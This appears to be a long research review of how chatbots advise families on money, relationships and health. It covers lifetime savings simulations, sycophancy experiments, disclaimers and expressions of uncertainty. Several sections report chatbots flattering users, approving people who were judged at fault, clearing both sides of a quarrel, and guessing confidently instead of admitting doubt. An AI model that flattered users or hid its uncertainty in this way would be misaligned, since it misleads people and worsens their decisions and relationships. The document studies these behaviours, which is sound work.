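Three-quarters of the participants used AI regularly or frequently, two-thirds had already used it for personal finance, and the group averaged 2.66 out of 3 on a financial knowledge test, so they were not typical of the families who might need such advice. They judged a stranger's decision and only said what they would do in the stranger's place.

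### How good the chatbot's advice is

Choukhmane and colleagues tested the quality of a chatbot's money advice using questions from ordinary people instead of writing their own. They asked 1,000 American adults recruited through Prolific to describe their finances to a chatbot and then ask for advice on spending and on investing. The descriptions averaged just 43 words, and only about a third contained a dollar amount.

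The team then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. Every year, each person received a question written by someone of similar age, income and job status, with the figures changed to match. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words, and a second model turned the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation added raises, job losses and market swings, and each person's finances carried over to the next year.

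In the simulation, following the advice produced sensible finances over a lifetime. More than a fifth of every age group in the team's survey had less than $10,000 in savings and investments, whereas virtually everyone in the simulation had passed that mark by 30. A third of the respondents owned no shares. Nearly all the simulated people owned some, mostly through funds that spread money across many companies, and they held less in shares from about 45 onwards. GPT-5.2 also raised matters that people had left out. Only 6% of respondents mentioned having cash within easy reach, but 84% of GPT-5.2's answers did.

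GPT-5.2's advice was worse after a job loss. Simulated income fell by about half, and the recommended spending fell by a similar proportion, even for people with plenty of savings. Suppose a couple normally spends $4,000 a month, has $20,000 saved and now has $2,000 a month coming in. The advice would have them live on roughly $2,000 a month, although their savings would let them keep spending $4,000 for ten months. In the economists' model of good planning, spending barely falls after a job loss because people draw on their savings.

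Some caution is reasonable, since the couple doesn't know whether finding the next job will take three months or fifteen. Real households also cut back sharply when someone loses a job. But a family that halves its spending while it has $20,000 in the bank may be needlessly giving up a child's swimming lessons or a car repair.

GPT-5.2's advice was generally too frugal. The team calculated that it would be ideal for someone who valued enjoyment a year from now 3.4% more than the same enjoyment today (a discount factor of 1.034). Economists normally assume that people value future enjoyment less. In retirement, more than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, in line with a popular rule of thumb. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the high savings targets may make up for people's tendency to save less than they are told to, but someone who followed them exactly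 would spend too little.

The simulation provides little evidence about debt, although "debt" was among the most prominent words in people's questions. The simulated people couldn't borrow, and the team left out housing, insurance and credit. The results therefore support asking a chatbot how much to save or how to spread investments, but not asking it how to deal with overdue credit cards.

### The same finances, a different question

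The advice also depended on how people asked their questions. The team wrote a structured version that gave the person's age, income, job status and savings, stated assumptions about taxes and investment returns, and asked for professional advice based on planning over a lifetime. With this version, recommended spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner, and the discount factor fell to 0.99. The planning instructions seem to have made the difference, because the advice after a job loss stayed nearly the same when the researchers added the person's full financial details to the ordinary questions.

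Few families would write such a question. A typical respondent asked where to invest $50 to start with and $25 a month after that, according to Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*. These differences add up over a lifetime. The team ran the simulation again with questions from one group of respondents at a time, holding incomes and market returns fixed:

| Whose questions the simulation used | Wealth at 60 | Main reason |
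|---|---|---|
| People who missed at least one of five financial knowledge questions, against those who missed none | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | Less money in shares |
| People who had not recently used AI for money advice, against those who had | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | Lower recommended saving |
| Women, against men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | Less money in shares |

People who know less about money may therefore get advice that leaves them with less money, although holding fewer shares also carries less risk. Part of the gap between women and men came from how GPT-5.2 responded to the writer's gender. The researchers took questions that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Adding "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" lowered the recommended share of money in diversified stock funds by 0.54 percentage points in a single year. Differences in what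 men and women wrote accounted for another 0.96 points.

The recommended yearly spending varied even when the team repeated the same question. Across five tries at each question, the standard deviation was typically about $3,200. A husband and wife who each paste the same paragraph into ChatGPT could get budgets thousands of dollars apart, and each could believe that the chatbot agreed with them.

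Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra produced similar patterns, including the sharp cuts after a job loss. Newer models have appeared since and may handle unemployment better, but their advice will still depend on what people choose to tell them.

### When money is at stake

Choukhmane and colleagues simulated people who follow a chatbot's advice every year for 68 years, and they stress that their results apply only to people who follow the advice they receive. In the South Korean pension experiment, real people followed the AI's advice only partly. Among participants who changed their investments after seeing its recommendation, 95% moved towards it, and on average they went about halfway.

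People who overrated their own first choice followed the advice less closely. When Choi and colleagues asked the 400 participants to compare their first portfolio with the AI's, 27% believed their own offered both a higher return and a lower risk, but this was true for only 3%. Those who were mistaken changed their portfolios as much as everyone else, but less of that change was toward the AI's portfolio. The researchers asked about these beliefs only after people had made their final choice, so the beliefs may not have caused the difference. The performance bonus was at most 30,000 won, a little over $20, and the pension was imaginary, so people had less reason to be careful than they would with their own retirement savings.

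That experiment had no human adviser, and in the charity lottery neither a chatbot nor a human adviser detectably changed what people gave. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) found a small preference for humans. People decided how much money, up to €100,000 and presumably imaginary, to give a financial adviser to invest. They entrusted somewhat less to an AI adviser than to a human one (d = −0.27), but this comparison was exploratory and the evidence for it is modest. Telling people that the AI had been certified or formally proven correct made no significant difference.

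The strongest evidence on real investments comes from a large European savings bank. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) compares customers who received investment advice from an AI system alone with customers whose advice was decided by a human banker who had seen the AI's. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments. HEC Paris, a business school, reports an increase of 15.5 percentage points among 137 customers deciding whether to invest in personal loans.

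The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, and customers whose advice involved a banker earned more because they followed good advice more often. The same trust would have cost them money if the advice had been bad. Both groups got advice that drew on AI, so the experiment doesn't show how closely customers would have followed a banker working alone. The system was also built for this one task, unlike the chatbots families use. Still, the experiment suggests that people with their own money at stake want a person to have checked the machine's answer, even when the check adds little to its quality.

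## Asking a chatbot about relatives, or instead of them

People also ask chatbots about their relatives, for example whether it was fair to shout at a teenager or who is right in an argument about a mother's care. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how often chatbots take the user's side in such matters and how their agreement affects the user. The paper cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice, though that survey was a dating company's annual study of single people.

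### How often chatbots take the user's side

The team sent 11,587 messages to 11 chatbots, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It calculated the share of replies that approved of what the user had done or planned, counting only replies that clearly approved or disapproved.

| Messages | Number | People approved | Chatbots approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions asking for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
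| Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing something harmful, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | | 47% |

The posts in the second row came from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. Human approval in that row is zero because the team picked only posts where readers had blamed the writer.

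Stanford University, where most of the research team works, reported in *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* that chatbots endorsed the user 49% more often than humans did, but that figure is the average gap in percentage points. On the open questions, chatbots approved more than twice as often as people. These rates exclude replies without a clear verdict. The typical chatbot's rate on open questions is based on only 885 of 3,027 replies, so most of its replies probably neither approved nor criticized.

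### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two, people imagined being the person at fault in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot supported them about as often as ordinary products do, and the other did not.

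The table gives the estimated difference that an agreeing reply made, compared with a disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated author varied (801) | Own quarrel, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
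| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own quarrels, the case closest to family life. Willingness to apologise changed by a modest half a point (margin of error 0.22 to 0.75). The messages people wrote to the other person in the conflict differed more, with 75% apologising or admitting fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an agreeing one.

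Agreement made people feel more in the right, and less willing to make amends, to about the same degree whether the team said that a person or AI had written the reply. This was so even though people trusted the reply more when they were told a person had written it (by 0.56 for competence and 1.09 for integrity). A mother who thinks little of chatbots may therefore be as open to flattery from one as a mother who admires them. The result also suggests that a sister who simply agrees with her could do as much harm, though the participants thought they were reading a stranger's words.

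An adviser's agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Stanford reported that participants rated the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots as equally objective, perhaps partly because chatbots rarely tell users outright that they are right. For example, when a man asked whether he had been wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a chatbot replied that his actions seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

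The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared approval only with disapproval. There was no group without a chatbot, and when the team tried neutral replies, readers often took them as approval. So the experiments can't show whether agreement made people more stubborn or disapproval made them more contrite. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who had used the agreeing chatbot did not blame the other party more or take that person's perspective less than those who had used the neutral one. It is fairly well established that people are readier to apologise after talking to a chatbot that challenges them than to one that agrees with them, but it is much less clear that an agreeing chatbot leaves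 them worse off than asking nobody.

### Two parents and one bedtime

Suppose two parents argue over their six-year-old daughter's bedtime. The mother has to wake her at half past six for school and wants the light off by eight. The father gets home at half past seven and keeps her up until nine, because otherwise he sees her only at weekends. On Tuesday the mother called him selfish in front of the child.

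That night she asks a chatbot whether it is unreasonable to expect him to keep to the bedtime they had agreed on. It replies that children need consistency and that she has every reason to feel undermined. In the next room he asks whether it was fair to call him selfish for wanting an hour with his daughter. It replies that his wish is natural and that the remark must have hurt.

Neither reply is false, because each parent asked about the other's worst moment. But both parents now think an outsider has looked at the quarrel and sided with them. If they react as the participants in the live chats did, each will feel more in the right, and be a little less willing to apologise, than if the chatbot had criticised them. This is an extrapolation, because Cheng and colleagues heard only one side of each quarrel.

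Chatbots often tell both sides of a dispute that they are not at fault. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues at Stanford (2026) took 1,591 forum posts in which readers had judged the writer not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. On average, the 11 chatbots tested judged both parties not at fault in 48% of these pairs. In one pair, a mother had told her daughter "You know nothing, you are young and stupid" during an argument about birth control. GPT-4o judged each of them not at fault in her own version, while Google's Gemini found the mother at fault both times.

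The test asked only for a verdict, and a real reply would say more. An adviser who hears a different account can also reasonably reach a different conclusion, and GPT-4o may have added excuses when it retold the stories. Perhaps no one is at fault in the bedtime quarrel. The parents are misled because each mistakes a judgement on one side of the story for a judgement on the whole.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test with newer models and compared the app or website that families use with the API, a channel for software developers that researchers usually use. With ChatGPT-5.3, the consumer version cleared both parties 24 percentage points more often than the API version did. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cleared both parties less often in the consumer version (43%) than through the API (82%). All four companies'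 consumer versions were also more likely than their API versions to soften criticism that readers thought the writer deserved. Most published tests may therefore understate how agreeable a parent's own chatbot is.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people who leaned in opposite directions on a decision ended up closer together after discussing it with a chatbot than people who had not used one. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. They first said which way they were leaning, and then some discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet the gap between people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who used it. Of 249 researchers whom the team asked to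 predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people with opposite leanings further apart.

Instructing the chatbot to be even more agreeable weakened this effect but did not reverse it. Conlon and Schwardmann think people discount the flattery roughly as much as they expect it, but still use the information. People moved closer together when the chatbot gave more facts and arguments for the other side.

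That explanation is less reassuring for family quarrels than for investments. A chatbot can tell the father how much sleep a six-year-old needs, which might move him towards his wife's view. It can't tell him how she feels about doing every school morning alone unless he mentions it. In the Science experiments, replies that agreed with the user were also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. So two parents may move closer on the facts about sleep without getting any closer on whether one of them is being selfish.

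### Strangers as the yardstick

Whether chatbots are unusually agreeable depends on whom they are compared with. Maier and colleagues object that the human answers in the Science study came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people expect to argue. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University made a similar point in a letter that Science printed in July 2026. As quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng wrote that highly rated online comments or expert answers may not reflect real social life, where humans "are also likely to behave sycophantically."

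The objection has some merit, but most of the gap remained in a fairer comparison. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, which gave both kinds of adviser similar instructions, the chatbot affirmed people's plans more often than the human advisers did (87% against 47%). Those figures are close to the 87% and 39% for open questions in the Science study, although the two teams counted approval somewhat differently. The objection doesn't apply to the experiments on apologising, because they compared two kinds of reply rather than chatbots with people.

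In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues told Meng that they had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a chatbot to be a neutral outsider. Paid online judges had given similar results. Cheng and colleagues accepted that people close to the user might respond differently, because they have to live with the consequences, and that whether this would widen or narrow the gap "remains an open question". For families, this is the most important question, because a mother-in-law may be less ready to agree than a best friend.

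Chatbots can also easily give better advice than strangers on a forum. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 requests for help with self-discipline from another Reddit forum. They showed the replies, without saying who or what had written them, to people who give advice in their daily work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors. These raters ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the comment that forum readers had voted best, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. The top comment is usually a stranger's quick response to a few paragraphs, without the years of knowledge that a brother could draw on.

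### Five days of relationship advice

The experiments so far in this section lasted one sitting, but people who confide in a chatbot tend to go back. The Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues is therefore useful for its repeated conversations as well as its findings about following advice. Its 992 participants talked to the chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day about topics such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained relationship.

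Most of the changes came with repeated conversations. Each day, people felt slightly closer to the chatbot (d = 0.19 per day), found it more competent (0.15) and more useful (0.12), and described their conversations as deeper and more intimate (0.12). By the end of the week, they also found it more acceptable for people to seek advice, care or friendship from chatbots. The largest increase in acceptance, about three-quarters of a point, was for people sharing intimate information with a chatbot.

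Personalisation made little difference. People felt no closer to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, or to one that had a profile of them, than to the plain version. The number of personal details people disclosed rose faster over the week with the version that remembered, though the average difference from the plain version was not quite significant. People who used either personalised version were less likely than the others to endorse asking chatbots for advice as a general practice (d = −0.23 with memory and −0.16 with the profile).

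Before and after the trial, people rated how comfortable they would be asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert for advice. After five days they were most comfortable with the chatbot. Friends and experts scored a little over 0.6 points lower, and acquaintances about 1.3 points lower, after adjusting for people's initial ratings. Comfort with asking other people fell among those who used the plain chatbot or the one with a memory, but comfort with asking friends and experts held steady among those whose chatbot had a profile.

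Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. That is a guess, and the difference from the plain chatbot was statistically reliable only for experts (d = 0.29), not for friends (d = 0.25). A larger problem is that everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the chatbot lowered people's comfort with asking others or whether five days of thinking about difficult relationships would have done so anyway. The team also didn't ask about relatives.

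### A chatbot against a friend or relative

Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison with families. They asked 228 people to describe a personal problem and say what kinds of support they would want from a named person close to them or from a chatbot. People wanted more understanding and care from the person than from the chatbot (d = 0.77), and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64). They wanted practical information equally from both.

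In a further study of 391 people, an agreeing chatbot provided more of that understanding (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73) than a neutral one, but no more information. Another 592 people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally take their problem to, and discussed the problem with a chatbot first. Those who had used the agreeing version expected to need slightly more effort to make this person understand (d = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger when the person was a friend or relative than when it was a partner.

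The team then followed 1,364 people for three weeks, with up to 12 conversations each. People generally still preferred to ask close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the agreeing chatbot than among users of the neutral one (d = 0.19). Users of the agreeing chatbot were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70, d = 0.20). They spent as much time with other people as before and didn't feel less understood by them.

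These results are the best available, but they are limited. No relative gave advice in these studies; participants only imagined a conversation with a relative or rated how inclined they were to have one. Cheng and colleagues used strangers' written verdicts, Maier and colleagues used paid strangers, and Akbulut and colleagues asked about friends. In Stanford's report, Myra Cheng recommended that people not use AI "as a substitute for people for these kinds of things". That may be good advice, but no experiment described here has tested whether those people would have done better than the AI.

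The advantage of relatives over a chatbot is therefore partly inferred. They know things that the person asking leaves out, and the Oxford trial suggests that people leave out a lot. One post in *ELEPHANT* came from someone who was looking after their sick mother and expected their brother's business to keep paying them while they did. Forum readers judged the writer to be at fault. GPT-4o called the frustration understandable and praised the writer's wish to be there for their mother, while GPT-5 replied that the brother had no obligation to pay unless the business had a policy on leave. A sister might know that the brother had promised the money, or that he had been sitting with their mother every night. Carers of ageing parents often have to make such decisions with siblings, and one sibling's account to a chatbot is a poor basis for them.

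Relatives also have to live with the outcome, which can make them franker than a chatbot or more careful. Cheng and colleagues didn't claim to know which. Relatives can also give practical help, which Ibrahim and colleagues did not include among the four kinds of support they measured. A grandmother who takes the six-year-old on Thursdays may settle the bedtime quarrel better than any advice about it.

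The evidence on what relatives lack is more direct, and comes mostly from people's own accounts. First-time mothers in Istanbul thought their relatives' knowledge of babies was out of date. Some South Asian mothers turned to chatbots to avoid criticism at home, and more than a third of Americans who asked AI about their health gave privacy as a major reason. Relatives are rarely neutral either. The mother's sister will hear about the bedtime quarrel from the mother, as the chatbot did, and she has probably had a view of the father for years. But everyone knows she may favour the mother, whereas participants in the Science experiments thought the agreeing chatbot was as objective as the one that criticised them.

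### Letting a chatbot hear both sides

A chatbot that supports whoever is typing might behave differently if both parents were in the conversation. One couple in *Supporting Couples' Social Well-being in Daily Life* (2026), a study in which couples designed technology for their own use, proposed an assistant somewhat like this, though they hadn't yet used one. They got on well face to face but misunderstood each other's text messages, and wanted an assistant that would notice the start of a conflict and prompt them to calm down, reflect and consider the other's position. They saw it as a mediator, not an adviser. They disliked other tools that relied on a language model to help them reflect on their feelings, because the model might misread emotions or make their messages seem insincere.

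Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, randomly gave people in a dispute an AI mediator, an inexperienced human mediator or none. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did, and it suggested trade-offs more often. There was weaker evidence that it helped people find settlements that left both better off when the dispute allowed for one. A trained family mediator would have been a harder comparison, and people in an experiment don't have to live together afterwards.

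One trade-off for the two parents might be that the father keeps his daughter up until half past eight on two evenings and gets her ready for school the next mornings. A chatbot could suggest this to either parent alone, but that parent would then have to bring it to the other as "what the chatbot thinks", after a conversation the other hadn't seen.

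## How a chatbot should state its limits: what has been tested

A chatbot could admit a limit by saying that it has heard only one parent's side of a bedtime quarrel, that it isn't a doctor, that it is unsure of one figure, that it needs to know the child's age, or that a nurse should see the child tonight. These statements are meant to affect the user in different ways, and researchers have tested some far more thoroughly than others.

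| Way of stating a limit | Example | How it is meant to work |
|---|---|---|
| Saying it is an AI | "I'm an AI, not a doctor." | The reader gives the advice the weight a machine deserves |
| General disclaimer | "This isn't medical advice and may contain mistakes." | The reader stays on guard with every answer |
| Doubt about one claim | "I'm not sure this dose is right for a baby." | The reader checks that claim and uses the rest |
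| Asking for missing facts | "How old is he?" | The answer improves before the reader sees it |
| Naming whom to consult and how soon | "Ring the nurse line tonight." | The reader reaches someone who can examine the child |

### Saying it is an AI

In the label experiments, many readers overlooked the label, and those who noticed it trusted the answer only slightly less, so there is little reason to expect much from a chatbot saying that it is an AI. Someone who opens ChatGPT already knows this, so the statement is most useful where people may not know, as in a clinic's message portal or an app with a human name.

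The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), approved in October 2025, forbids any term or phrase in an AI product or its advertising that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice. It lets the state's licensing boards enforce existing bans on protected titles against companies that develop or deploy AI. Each use of a forbidden term or phrase is a separate violation, and a board can ask a court for an injunction. Before that, the state's rules explicitly covered only people and corporations posing as medical providers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists a health workers' union and the state's medical association as the bill's sponsors. It lists the board's own first steps as a newsletter item and a new enforcement code.

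The law restricts what a chatbot may imply about itself but doesn't regulate the quality of its advice. A chatbot that told a parent to ignore a dangerous fever would not break this law as long as it claimed no licence. It's less clear how a board would treat a label such as "AI nurse", which doesn't suggest a human but does use a protected title. The law covers only health professions, so it doesn't stop a chatbot from calling itself a certified financial planner.

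An older Californian rule requires more but covers fewer organisations. With some exceptions, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use AI to write to patients about their clinical information must say so and explain how to reach a human. The rule doesn't cover a family that asks a general-purpose chatbot the same question, because the company behind the chatbot isn't a health provider.

### The disappearing disclaimer

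General disclaimers have become rare in chatbots' answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 medical questions of the kind people type into search engines. Between February and April 2025 they asked models released from 2022 onwards each question three times. They counted a disclaimer if the answer stated the model's own limits, for example that it was an AI or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

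The decline was less smooth than those averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, more than twice GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate. Of the four 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 gave none, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave one in 1.8% of answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%. The team reports a similar fall for questions about medical images, to 1.05% in 2025, but this is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown. Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to between 26% and 69% of its answers about images, depending on the type, so a simple average of the four models would be about 10%.

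The study didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. It therefore shows that chatbots have mostly stopped describing themselves as unqualified, but not that they have stopped sending people to clinicians. The team also used the channel for software developers, so it would have missed any notice that an app displays under its text box.

Across all years, disclaimers were most common in answers about symptoms (14.1%) and mental health (12.6%). They were rarest in answers about emergencies (4.8%) and about medicines and their interactions (2.5%), where a wrong answer can do harm within hours. Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer suited to the seriousness of the question. But they only counted them and did not test how disclaimers affect readers, so it is unknown whether the fall from 26.3% to 0.97% made people less careful.

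It may have made little difference, because a sentence that accompanies every answer applies equally to good and bad ones and can't help a reader tell them apart. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment has the same weakness, and it is on a web page that few parents will have read by the time a child is ill.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can help people by expressing doubt about an answer if it does so more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how people react to such doubt. In September 2023 they had 404 American adults answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the team adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, and everyone could look things up elsewhere. The AI answers were right for four questions and wrong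 for the other four. One group saw the answers with no expression of doubt. For two other groups, half the answers opened with one, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

People who saw first-person doubt agreed with the AI less often than people who saw none (74.8% against 80.9%) and gave more right answers (72.8% against 63.9%). Impersonal doubt moved both figures in the same directions, but chance could explain the changes. People with no AI gave the most right answers (74.2%), which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

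The team then looked separately at the questions the AI had got right and those it had got wrong. This analysis was exploratory, so the exact figures deserve less confidence. The table gives the share of people whose final answer was right.

| Wording | AI right, no doubt | AI right, with doubt | AI wrong, no doubt | AI wrong, with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
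| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Expressions of doubt helped people resist wrong answers but also led some to reject right ones. The first-person wording raised people's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the answer was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 when the answer was right. It therefore improves accuracy overall only if more than about 26% of the answers that carry it are wrong (3.0 divided by 3.0 + 8.4). The impersonal wording raised accuracy by 15.2 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 11.7 on right ones, so its threshold is about 43%. These thresholds apply only if all mistakes are equally bad. A parent asking whether a baby needs a doctor would want to hear the doubt at a much lower error rate.

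First-person doubt also seems to have affected answers that didn't include it. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group got 43.6% of questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw any doubt and 32.8% in the impersonal group. Impersonal doubt therefore affected only the answers it was attached to. The wider effect of first-person doubt may be useful when an AI is wrong half the time, but it also came with less willingness to use the system. On a five-point scale, willingness was 2.91 in the first-person group, 3.25 in the group without doubt and 3.36 in the impersonal group. A company that wants people to come back therefore has a commercial reason not to let its chatbot express doubt in the first person.

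Training may also discourage chatbots from expressing doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that the human ratings developers use to teach models which replies people prefer are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. The models they tested seldom volunteered doubt, and when told to state their confidence, they got an average of 47% of their confident answers wrong. Those models are now old, but a more durable finding is that people relied heavily on answers with or without words of certainty, so a plain statement may already sound confident.

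In its design guidance, Microsoft cites the 2024 experiment and recommends that AI products express uncertainty in the first person. It also warns that measures to reduce overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with a product's actual users.

### Whether a model knows when to doubt

In the 2024 experiment the researchers added the doubt at random, so it gave no indication of which answers were wrong. A real chatbot could do better if it recognised the limits of its knowledge. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures something close to this. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

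In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon is 4%.

GPT-6.2 Astra answers a larger share of questions correctly than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so Gemini's lower rate of wrong guesses doesn't make it the more knowledgeable model. Suppose one model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 60 (both figures are invented). If the first guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, it gives about 15 wrong answers and admits about 10 times that it doesn't know. If the second guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, it gives about 2 wrong answers and makes about 38 admissions. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones puts the two almost level, at 60 and 58. But when the first model gives an answer, it is wrong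 about one time in six, compared with about one in thirty for the second. A tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has one of the lowest rates of wrong guesses in the test, at 8%, presumably because it declines a great many questions.

A family learns more when the second model declines to answer than when the first model answers fluently, but the second model would also leave them without an answer more often. Whether that is a good trade depends on what they would do next. A parent who can easily call a doctor loses little when a chatbot declines, while one who can't may be left guessing.

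Companies also use the same term for different measurements. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's September launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which changed to 2% about three hours later. Within days, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model at 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. Artificial Analysis's figure is bound to look larger because it leaves out questions the model got right. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51% and the later 59% come from different versions of the test and don't show that the newer model guesses more.

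The test covers health among other subjects, but it doesn't involve a user, and the answer to a parent's question about fever is probably better documented than the answers to most of its questions. Its rates mainly show that some models guess far more readily than others, so developers have at least some control over how much doubt a chatbot expresses.

### Explanations and sources

A chatbot can also let readers find its weak points themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI called Theta. The study had the same lead researcher as the 2024 experiment. Each answer was right or wrong and came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

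| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Would ask a follow-up (right answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% |

When answers came without an explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the study used questions that most people get wrong. An explanation increased agreement in both cases. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a good statement of limits should. Most chatbots explain their answers without being asked, so the most relevant comparison in practice is between an explanation alone and an explanation with sources. Adding sources to an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%, a modest protection.

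Sources alone protected people best from wrong answers. But on these figures, they lead to more right decisions than sources plus an explanation only if the chatbot is wrong on more than about 43% of questions. A modern chatbot should be wrong much less often than that about common illnesses, so adding an explanation should lead to more right decisions.

The sources can't have worked mainly through careful reading, because 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a source ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when sources were shown but not opened and 19.5% when there were none. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and even they usually ended up with a wrong answer. In the 2024 experiment, people reported basing between 64% and 72% of their answers on their own reading of the links, but they had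 opened a link for only 31% to 35%. This is another reason to doubt the parents who told Lurie they always double-check AI advice.

The 2025 team also chose real, relevant sources that tended to be accurate. In Google's AI summaries, the cited page doesn't support about one claim in nine, and in such cases a link can make a wrong answer seem more credible.

People are more likely to catch a chatbot's mistake when they can see it in the answer than when they have to look it up. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South America's people in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with the self-contradicting answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. So a chatbot that shows the figures behind its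 advice gives readers some chance of catching a mistake, if they can do the arithmetic.

### The cost of a good question

The Oxford trial found that people often leave out the facts that matter. Chatbots that interview their users produce better lists of possible causes. Asking questions also admits a limit without sounding unsure, which may be why people like it. A newer experiment, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a drawback. In it, 180 adults used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as renting a flat, buying a car or planning a trip. Half answered two questions about their preferences before getting a reply, and the rest got one at once. Each person saw three replies, two of which broke one of the stated requirements. For example, someone who needed a smart lock fitted within a week might get a plan in which the lock took two weeks to arrive.

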